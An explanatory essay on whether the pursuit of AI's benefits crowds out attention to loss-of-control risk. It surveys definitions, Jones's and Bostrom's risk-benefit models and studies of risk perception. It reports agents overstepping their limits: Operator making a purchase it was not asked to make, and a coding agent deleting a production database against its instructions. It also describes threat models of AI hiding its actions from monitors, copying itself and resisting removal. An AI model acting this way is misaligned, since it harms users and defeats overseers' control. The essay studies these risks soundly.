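# Whether pursuing the benefits of advanced AI diminishes attention to loss-of-control risk

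## What do "loss of control" and "attention" mean here?

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do so for the benefits they expect in medicine, science and economic growth, and many of them rely on testing to keep it under human control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes both positions in its policy statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. It says that it builds AI for its potential to transform everyone's lives, that it tests models before and after release, and that, if progress comes in steps rather than one leap, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement tipped the company towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible proof of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz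 (2026) criticises how Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes about the benefits. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei opens essays with stories of AI's great potential and asserts, more than argues, that all will go well if everyone does their job. In these critics' view, talk of benefits and talk of testing both make the risk of losing control easier to neglect.

Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions are broadly similar but differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, uses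 a stricter definition. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

In one small case, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input), to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to ask first. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the European wording, read literally, would count this as loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the system. The Safety Report's wording would not, because nothing stopped the user from taking over again.

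### Two routes

On the active route, an AI system gets round or opposes the people in charge of it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods and hiding what it does from monitors. It needs a propensity to use them harmfully, most plausibly because of misalignment, meaning that it has aims or takes actions its developers and users did not intend. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A system with access to cloud computing could in principle copy itself to new machines, while a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity.

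Experts disagree sharply about whether all three will ever coincide. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem first. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not cause such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas. Models have advanced considerably since then.

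Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In their view, a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but a misaligned system may also stay controllable if the safeguards around it are good enough. A developer can therefore work on the model's aims, the safeguards, or both, and a failure in one does not necessarily cause loss of control.

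In the passive route, people hand over decisions because the AI seems to decide better, faster or more cheaply, until they can no longer take the decisions back. The AI does not have to resist them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) gives the reasoning in steps: AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions; people therefore give them most decisions wherever competence matters; the systems may also gain decisions nobody meant to give them, by manipulating the situation; people then no longer control the future, and it goes badly by human values. The main counterargument on the same page, which is a good one, is that people already own software far superior to themselves at many tasks, and owning it has not generally disempowered them.

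The counterargument depends on people keeping the means to reverse course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both practical influence over important decisions and, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. A hospital that relies on diagnostic software has not lost control in this sense, but it has moved some way towards losing it if its doctors can no longer do the work unaided. There is early evidence of this kind of decline. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. One study of one skill is far from showing a civilisation that cannot reverse course, but it does show the first step towards one.

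This route matters a great deal to the question of benefits because the harm comes from AI being useful. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in AI security, intelligence and related fields, and concluded that human oversight degrades as agents prove useful. After a run of good results, operators relax. They check outputs less critically, lose track of what an agent has done, and gradually transfer authority they never intended to give.

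Whether loss of control is active or passive does not determine how quickly it happens. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial from accidental loss of control, and its examples of the accidental kind include both a long slide into overdependence and interacting AI systems whose automated competition drains energy or financial markets before anyone can step in. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also treats speed as a separate dimension, ranging from an overt takeover to an accumulation of small vulnerabilities that ends at a trigger point.

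### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to all this by asking what researchers actually describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The unrequested purchase belongs here, as does a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing.
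- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, among them an AI system that locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The other four scenarios, all of them human extinction, fall here.

Stix and colleagues separate the first two degrees at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a United States government threshold for events of national significance. They do not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some cases may be early warnings.

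The scheme is useful for telling a deleted database from a catastrophe, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage to place each scenario on both the severity and persistence axes, which are supposed to be separate. Their graph therefore cannot show a loss that does little economic damage at first but never ends, which is roughly what a gradual handover would look like. They also exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, while conceding that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point nobody can date.

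The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control also concentrates on the active route. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. They also left out the passive route. Evidence about gradual loss is scarce partly because few people have looked for it.

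### What is it that people lose?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature discusses losing control at length without first establishing what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. Someone in control must be able to choose and change goals; have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; have enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and keep the parts of an organisation working towards the same ends.

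It follows that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a company may be in control of its AI while its customers, or the public, are not. It also follows that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and reportedly did the work of 700 agents. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Klarna had lost some of its capacity to get what it wanted, even though no AI had resisted anyone.

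This clarifies the term but makes it very broad. On this definition, as Chin and colleagues themselves say, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, and a bad outsourcing decision can qualify. On the narrower definition (being unable to direct, correct or stop a system), Klarna's managers never lost control of the assistant, because they could still stop relying on it, and did. The narrower definition suits a question about AI risk better, but anyone using it should still ask, as Chin and colleagues do, whose control is at stake. A developer's ability to switch off a model does not help a public that has no say in when the developer does so.

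### From training to release

Most decisions that affect control come between the start of a model's training and its release. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months (pretraining), then refine it with examples and feedback (post-training). Between rounds of refinement and before launch, they measure what it can do and deliberately make it fail so that they can fix the fault (stress testing). They may also use it inside the company (internal deployment), often before the public can use it or without ever releasing it, and outsiders see little of this use. They can then release it either through an app or programming interface, which they can monitor and update, or by publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), which nobody can take back afterwards.

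The stages overlap, and monitoring after release informs later versions. In iterative deployment, developers use this overlap deliberately, releasing models in steps and using what they learn to make the next step safer.

### Four senses of attention

To say that a company or a government "pays attention" to a risk can mean at least four things.

Attention can mean *belief* about how likely and how serious the risk is. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledges that some people in the field think the risks of very advanced AI are fictitious, then commits the company to "operate as if these risks are existential". That is about as strong as a stated belief gets, although a statement is only indirect evidence of what the people who made it think.

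Attention can mean *public talk*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that the next breakthrough, perhaps two years away, could produce a model that evades human control entirely, and called for an international AI arms control regime. The amount of public talk about risk changes with fashion as well as danger. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei said talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and given way to talk of opportunity, even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

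Attention can mean *resources*: money, staff and time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models' capabilities to projects that include alignment, the work of making models pursue what people intend. Such a number is harder to fake than a statement, but it is more informative when compared with the number of employees who stay on capabilities.

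Attention can also mean *decisions changed*. The same announcement included a changed decision. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. His essay argues for slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that it followed a September essay calling for a slowdown. A changed decision is the best evidence of attention, but it is also the hardest to verify, because it has to be compared with what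 would otherwise have happened, and outsiders have to take the original schedule on trust.

These four senses, belief, talk, resources and decisions, can diverge. A company's chief executive might give a sincere speech about loss of control every month and employ a large safety team, yet still release every model on the date the sales department picked a year earlier. A second company might never mention the subject but hold a model back for three months because of the risk. Counting speeches would wrongly rank the first company as more attentive. Where the senses conflict, decisions should count most, since belief, talk and money reduce the risk only if they eventually change what somebody does.

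### Two claims, often run together

The dispute between OpenAI and its critics contains two claims. The first is that pursuing the benefits of AI displaces attention from loss of control. This claim is about people and institutions, and it could be true of governments but not companies, or of what institutions say but not how they spend money. The second is that testing makes this displacement harmless, because control will improve if developers stress-test every release and fix what they find, no matter how little anyone else worries. This claim depends on what tests can detect and whether the fixes last.

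Either claim can be true without the other. Public inattention may do little harm if testing works as well as its defenders hope, and if it doesn't, the risk remains even where everyone is paying close attention. But the claims are connected, because testing itself requires attention in the form of staff, time, and someone willing to postpone a launch when the results are bad. Fewer speeches about the risk would not affect the tests, but a smaller testing team or a fixed launch date would weaken the testing that was supposed to make inattention safe.

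The passive route raises another difficulty for the second claim. Tests of a model are designed to find faults in the model, but when operators stop checking a system because it has been right so often, the fault is theirs. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting this fault requires watching how people responded to the agent rather than what the agent did.

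## How much risk would the benefits of AI justify?

Someone who talks mostly about the benefits of AI may have weighed the risk and decided that it is worth taking. Critics who accuse them of neglecting the risk would then be mistaken. Knowing how large the benefits might be, and how much risk they could reasonably justify, helps to distinguish such a judgement from neglect.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the best-known list of AI's potential benefits. Amodei thinks powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after its arrival. It could help cure most diseases, lengthen lives, treat mental illness and improve the ordinary workings of the mind. It could also strengthen democratic institutions and speed up growth in poor countries, though he expects a fair distribution to take deliberate effort. He ends by discussing what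 would give human life meaning in such a world. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered his sequel about the dangers.

If AI can do even part of this, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the idea of AI risk, now makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

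The 62 million is an upper limit on how many people would die because of a year's delay. The true number depends on how many of those deaths AI would prevent, and on whether building AI a year later would delay the cures by a full year. But even a tenth of 62 million is about six million people, so the argument deserves a serious answer.

### Jones's model

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones used two small models to work out what risk of extinction such gains could justify. He first set out the models in a 2023 working paper.

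In the simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and each year also carries a fixed probability of killing everyone. Running the AI for one more year makes sense as long as

(yearly risk of extinction) × (value of a year of life) < (yearly growth),

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. American estimates put a life at around $10 million, which works out at about $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

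With a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. With a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Nobody can currently measure the risk finely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

If society does go ahead, it should eventually stop. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar, so the value of a year of life rises. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then stop after 40 years,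 when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. At a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%.

### A worked example

A simplified case shows why the answer moves so much. Suppose AI would make everyone twenty times richer, immediately and permanently, but with some one-off chance of killing everyone. Death counts as zero. The gamble breaks even when the risk equals

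1 − (utility without AI ÷ utility with AI).

Call today's consumption 1, and set the scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

- With logarithmic utility, wellbeing is 6 + ln(consumption). It is 6 today and 6 + ln 20, or about 9, with AI. The break-even risk is 1 − 6/9, or about 33%.
- With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/consumption. It is 6 today and 7 − 1/20, or 6.95, with AI. The break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.95, or about 14%.

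Under the second formula, wellbeing can never exceed 7, however rich people become, and it is already 6. Becoming twenty times richer would bring it close to 7, and even infinite wealth would raise the break-even risk only to one in seven, or 14.3%. The logarithmic formula has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune would justify almost any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a risk aversion above 1. But the evidence for that assumption comes from people choosing between ordinary incomes, and no one has lived in a world where everyone is twenty times as rich as today's average American.

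### What longer lives change

Jones's second model also has a one-off risk of extinction, but it assumes the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI. People then lose less by giving up AI, because they will get richer anyway. At a risk aversion of 2, this halves the highest risk worth accepting, from one in seven to 7.1%. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

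| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, wealth justifies a risk of a few per cent, and longer life justifies a risk of more than a quarter. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive, and that extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Nearly all of the 29% in the middle row comes from the longer lives, since the same formula gives about 26% with the death rate halved and no extra growth.

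The case for accepting a large risk depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on economic growth. Under the more cautious assumptions, an AI company that promises only faster growth can justify very little risk.

### When to launch

Bostrom first considers only years of life, not consumption. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33%.

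Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the launch is delayed by a year, the average person has a one-in-40 chance of dying before it happens, but the extra research makes it safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points, close to the 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the same research lowers it by about five points in the first year, and the best delay is more than nine years. If it starts at 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

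Other assumptions shift these dates. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3%, the best choice under a 50% risk that research cannot reduce changes from launching now to never launching. When he assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, launching early looks better again. The old, the ill and the poor gain most from an early launch because they have less to lose or less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight brings the best date forward.

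A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the dangerous system is built, because researchers can then study it directly. This leads to his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results justify an earlier launch, so the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both gains come from acting on the results, and Bostrom warns that tests have little value if decision-makers won't do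 that.

He does not present any of this as a policy. A badly designed pause could push the work towards less careful developers or the military, or become a permanent ban. He also says that he has considered only the interests of people who already exist.

### Future generations

The conclusion depends heavily on that restriction. If everyone dies, the loss includes all the people who would have lived later, and Bostrom's earlier research found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. In Jones's model, if AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the weight on the distant future grows.

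Longer lives reverse this result. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption and very little discounting, Jones calculates an acceptable risk of 3.1% if death rates stay the same and 91.2% if they halve. Future people would live longer too, and with a constant birth rate there would be more of them alive at any time. A reader who does not think a larger population is better in itself has less reason to accept the 91.2%.

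Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is angrier about the restriction. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that politicians may take literally, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, defenders of the narrower view reply that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants, as falling birth rates suggest. They may be right, but a little concern for future generations is enough to change the best launch date. One reader re-ran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay would cut the risk at launch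 from about 19% to about 6%, and these people could still expect to live for 1,000 years.

### Who agreed to the risk?

A heart patient decides whether to accept the risk of an operation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. With AI, a few companies and governments would make that kind of decision for everybody.

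Häggström concedes that the medical standard of informed consent cannot simply be applied to AI, because no large project could go ahead if each person on Earth had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent from a solid majority of the world's population, given after elections in which voters understood what was at stake. No such elections have taken place, and it is hard to see who would organise a worldwide one. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom says that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the decision.

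The complaint has more force because no single level of risk suits everyone. Jones's model implies that the poor should accept more risk than the rich, and Bostrom's implies that the old should accept more than the young. Private interests also differ from the common interest. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks.

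Even an agreed limit on risk could fail if developers applied it to one release at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development over a 2% chance of extinction. Häggström points out that this figure has to cover AI development as a whole. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

### The same benefits by a safer route

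The break-even figures above mostly compare AI with doing without it. If people could get many of the same benefits later, or from narrower systems that are easier to control, the riskier system should get credit only for what it adds.

Suppose narrower systems could make everyone ten times richer at negligible risk, while the dangerous general system would make them twenty times richer. Having this alternative lowers the acceptable risk from the general system from 33% to about 8% with logarithmic utility, and from 14% to 0.7% with a risk aversion of 2. The tenfold figure is invented, but any good alternative lowers the acceptable risk.

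The same reasoning applies to medicine, where the case for taking risks is strongest. Bostrom accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments became foreseeable without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. He doubts that less advanced AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach patients. Critics in the discussion of his paper complain that he never estimates how likely anti-ageing treatments are without superintelligence, although they would greatly change his conclusions. This is a serious gap, since he varies many other assumptions in the paper.

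Delay can also be worthwhile in Jones's framework. Jones notes that he left out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause, and corrected code released in August 2025 showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

### The missing number

Jones's and Bostrom's recommendations both depend on the size of the risk, which neither of them estimates. In Jones's simpler model, with logarithmic utility, it is best to continue rapid growth for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year, but to stop immediately if it is 2%. In Bostrom's model, the starting risk can determine whether it is better to launch today or wait a decade. Anyone who wants to use their results therefore has to find out how dangerous the system is, which means paying attention to loss of control.

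People neglect the risk when they repeat a model's conclusion without the risk estimate behind it. Leaving the risk out has the same effect as setting it at zero, and at zero every one of these models favours going ahead. The omission can be innocent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, gave a summary of Bostrom's paper the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The summary mentions a "non-zero chance" of the death of the species, but Bostrom's dates depend on whether that chance is 1% or 50%. Jones told SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* that developers and investors recognise that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. To weigh that danger against the benefits, they also need to say how likely they think it is, and why.

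Jones and Bostrom may also define the risk too narrowly. They count only the death of everyone, but people might survive and permanently lose the ability to direct their future, perhaps by handing over decisions gradually. Counting this outcome as death would overstate the loss if people's lives were comfortable and understate it if their lives were worse than death.

When the calculation includes the risk, large benefits become a reason to spend more on reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on safety, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers,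 spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a planner acting for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny long-run risk of extinction. That share rises with the growth expected from AI, because extinction would then mean losing a richer future. On that reasoning, the developers who expect the most from AI should be the most willing to pay for its safety.

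## Do people who expect benefits from AI see less risk?

Jones and Bostrom treat benefit and risk as separate numbers and compare them, but most people do not judge the two separately. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. For example, they see vaccines and antibiotics as very useful and fairly safe, and food additives as dangerous and not much use. In reality, riskier technologies probably tend to be more beneficial, because societies tend to ban things that are very dangerous and do little good. The dangerous things that remain legal mostly have some benefit.

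If people judge AI in the same way, hoping for cures and economic growth could make them worry less about loss of control, even though those hopes are not evidence that control is secure.

### The affect heuristic

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes an explanation based on affect, the good or bad feeling that a person attaches to something. When someone thinks of nuclear power, the feeling comes first. The person then uses it as a mental shortcut, or heuristic, to judge both how risky and how beneficial nuclear power is, because that is easier than weighing evidence. Good news about the benefits should therefore lower the perceived risk, even if it contains no information about risk.

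In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues tested whether people rely more on feeling when they have no time to think. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants, and about half had only five seconds for each answer. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, where −1 means perfectly opposed and 0 means unrelated. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. This fits the theory, but the sample was small. When they instead calculated the correlation within each student's ratings, the gap between the two groups shrank (−0.45 against −0.33) and was hard to distinguish from chance.

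The second experiment tested whether information about a technology's risks would change how people rated its benefits, and vice versa. Participants read descriptions of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives that made either the risks or the benefits seem high or low. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original texts and a much larger sample of 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. Each person rated all three technologies from 1 to 10, read the descriptions, and rated them again.

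| What people read | The other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results match the prediction, but people who read that the benefits were low did not then see more risk. The first row matters most here because it shows that good news about benefits alone lowered perceived risk, by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Perceived risk also fell slightly in the second row, so a little of that drop may come from rating the same thing twice. That would leave an effect of about half a point.

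The correlations that researchers usually quote from these experiments look much stronger. Finucane and colleagues found −0.74, and the replication found −0.87 among Americans and −0.84 among Britons. In the replication, each correlation is based on 12 points, one for every combination of a technology and a type of description. It shows whether descriptions that clearly moved one rating also clearly moved the other in the opposite direction. None of these figures compares one person's opinions with another's. The effect is very regular, but it can still be modest in size.

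Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither version of this experiment shows that feelings are the cause. People might form an overall judgement of good or bad and use it to rate both risk and benefit, or they might take "risky" to mean "bad". In the second case, a lower risk rating would not necessarily mean that the person expected fewer accidents.

### How Germans and AI experts rate AI

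The same pattern appears in opinions about AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do in the next ten years, such as "improves our health" or "determines warfare". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100, and the ratings for the one statement directly about loss of control.

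| | All 71 statements: experts | All 71 statements: public | AI "can no longer be controlled by humans": experts | AI "can no longer be controlled by humans": public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 | −24 | 18 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 | 44 | 57 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 | −33 | −24 |
| Good or bad overall | −4 | −20 | −51 | −46 |

People who saw more benefit in AI saw less risk. The correlation was strong among the public (−0.64) and weaker among the experts (−0.30). But the experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether AI was good or bad overall. Perceived benefit predicted that judgement about twice as strongly as perceived risk among the public, and more than three times as strongly among the experts.

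The public's figure depends on the method. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper by the same team, compared the 71 statements with one another instead of comparing people, and found that risk carried about 70% of the weight of benefit. Risk and benefit together explained 96% of the differences in how good or bad the public thought the statements were. The perceived likelihood of a development made no significant difference, which is surprising if risk is understood as probability multiplied by harm.

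Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts give risk less weight because they are familiar with AI. But people who have built careers on AI also have reasons to like it, and those who found it frightening may never have entered the field. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether expecting benefits makes people see less risk, whether seeing less risk makes them expect more benefits, or whether a general attitude to technology produces both.

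The two groups disagreed much more about how likely loss of control is than about how bad it would be. The experts thought it unlikely that people would lose control of AI within ten years, while the public leaned towards thinking it likely. Yet the experts judged it at least as bad as the public did. Each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts would have rated the one about losing control, which is too few to draw much from small differences. They also answered before December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

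### What happens when people read good news about AI?

Unlike surveys, experiments can decide at random who hears about the benefits. In May 2024, American researchers assigned about 3,000 people to three groups. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of the same length on how AI would make these things worse, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

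The favourable article moved people 0.24 points towards the view that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and the unfavourable one moved them 0.67 points the other way. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points. The favourable article did not reduce that support, although the researchers had expected it to.

This is weaker evidence for the affect heuristic than it first appears. The researchers asked people to compare benefits with risks in a single question, so someone who became more hopeful about medicine but stayed just as worried about everything else would have given a higher answer. To detect a fall in perceived risk, they would have needed to ask about risk separately, as Efendic and colleagues did.

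*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested narrower messages on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more when combined with other policies. Others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of entire countries. A control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised belief that AI would be good for the environment by 21 points, and the unfavourable text lowered it by 29.

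The effect on regulation was much smaller. In their summary, Brodeur and colleagues write that positive messages reduced support for regulation, but their detailed results are less clear. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies fell by about four points overall, which was not statistically significant. They attributed half of the favourable texts to scientists and half to a news article, and only the news version produced a significant fall, of six points. The control group's average was 42, so even readers of the news version favoured stricter rules on average.

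Brodeur and colleagues also asked about AI's effect on humanity in general, which is closer to the subject of losing control. The favourable text made no measurable difference to the answers, while the unfavourable one lowered them by more than ten points. This may partly be because the favourable text was about heating and cooling buildings and the unfavourable one was about AI as a whole. But the favourable text did have an effect beyond its own topic, since it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, which has little to do with the energy use of buildings.

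In both experiments, reading one short piece of good news about AI made people like it somewhat more but had little or no effect on whether they wanted it regulated. These results are evidence against the idea that the public forgets about risk whenever somebody mentions a cure. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of advertising, speeches and daily use, because the researchers measured opinions just after a single reading. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might stop noticing the messages.

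### Trusting AI while seeing its risks

A large survey in China gives the clearest evidence that people can be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults in 31 provinces, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025. On seven-point scales, respondents in the main analysis rated AI's benefits at 4.97 on average and its risks at 4.50.

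The researchers distinguished four kinds of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs that it is competent, well-meaning and principled. All four were associated with seeing more benefit in AI. People who were readier to trust technology in general also saw slightly more risk in AI, while those who believed automated technology is well-meaning saw less, and this second relationship was about three times as strong. Believing the technology is competent or principled had no clear relationship with perceived risk after the researchers controlled for the other factors. People who knew more about AI saw both more benefit and more risk.

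The researchers call this combination "vigilant trust" and argue that people who are open to a new technology pay more attention to it, and so notice more of its good and bad sides. This is plausible, but the survey was correlational, and the main analysis left out more than a third of the respondents, mostly because they answered "do not know" to important questions. Those respondents had presumably paid the least attention to AI. The questionnaire also covered mainly familiar risks, such as job losses, invasions of privacy and biased algorithms.

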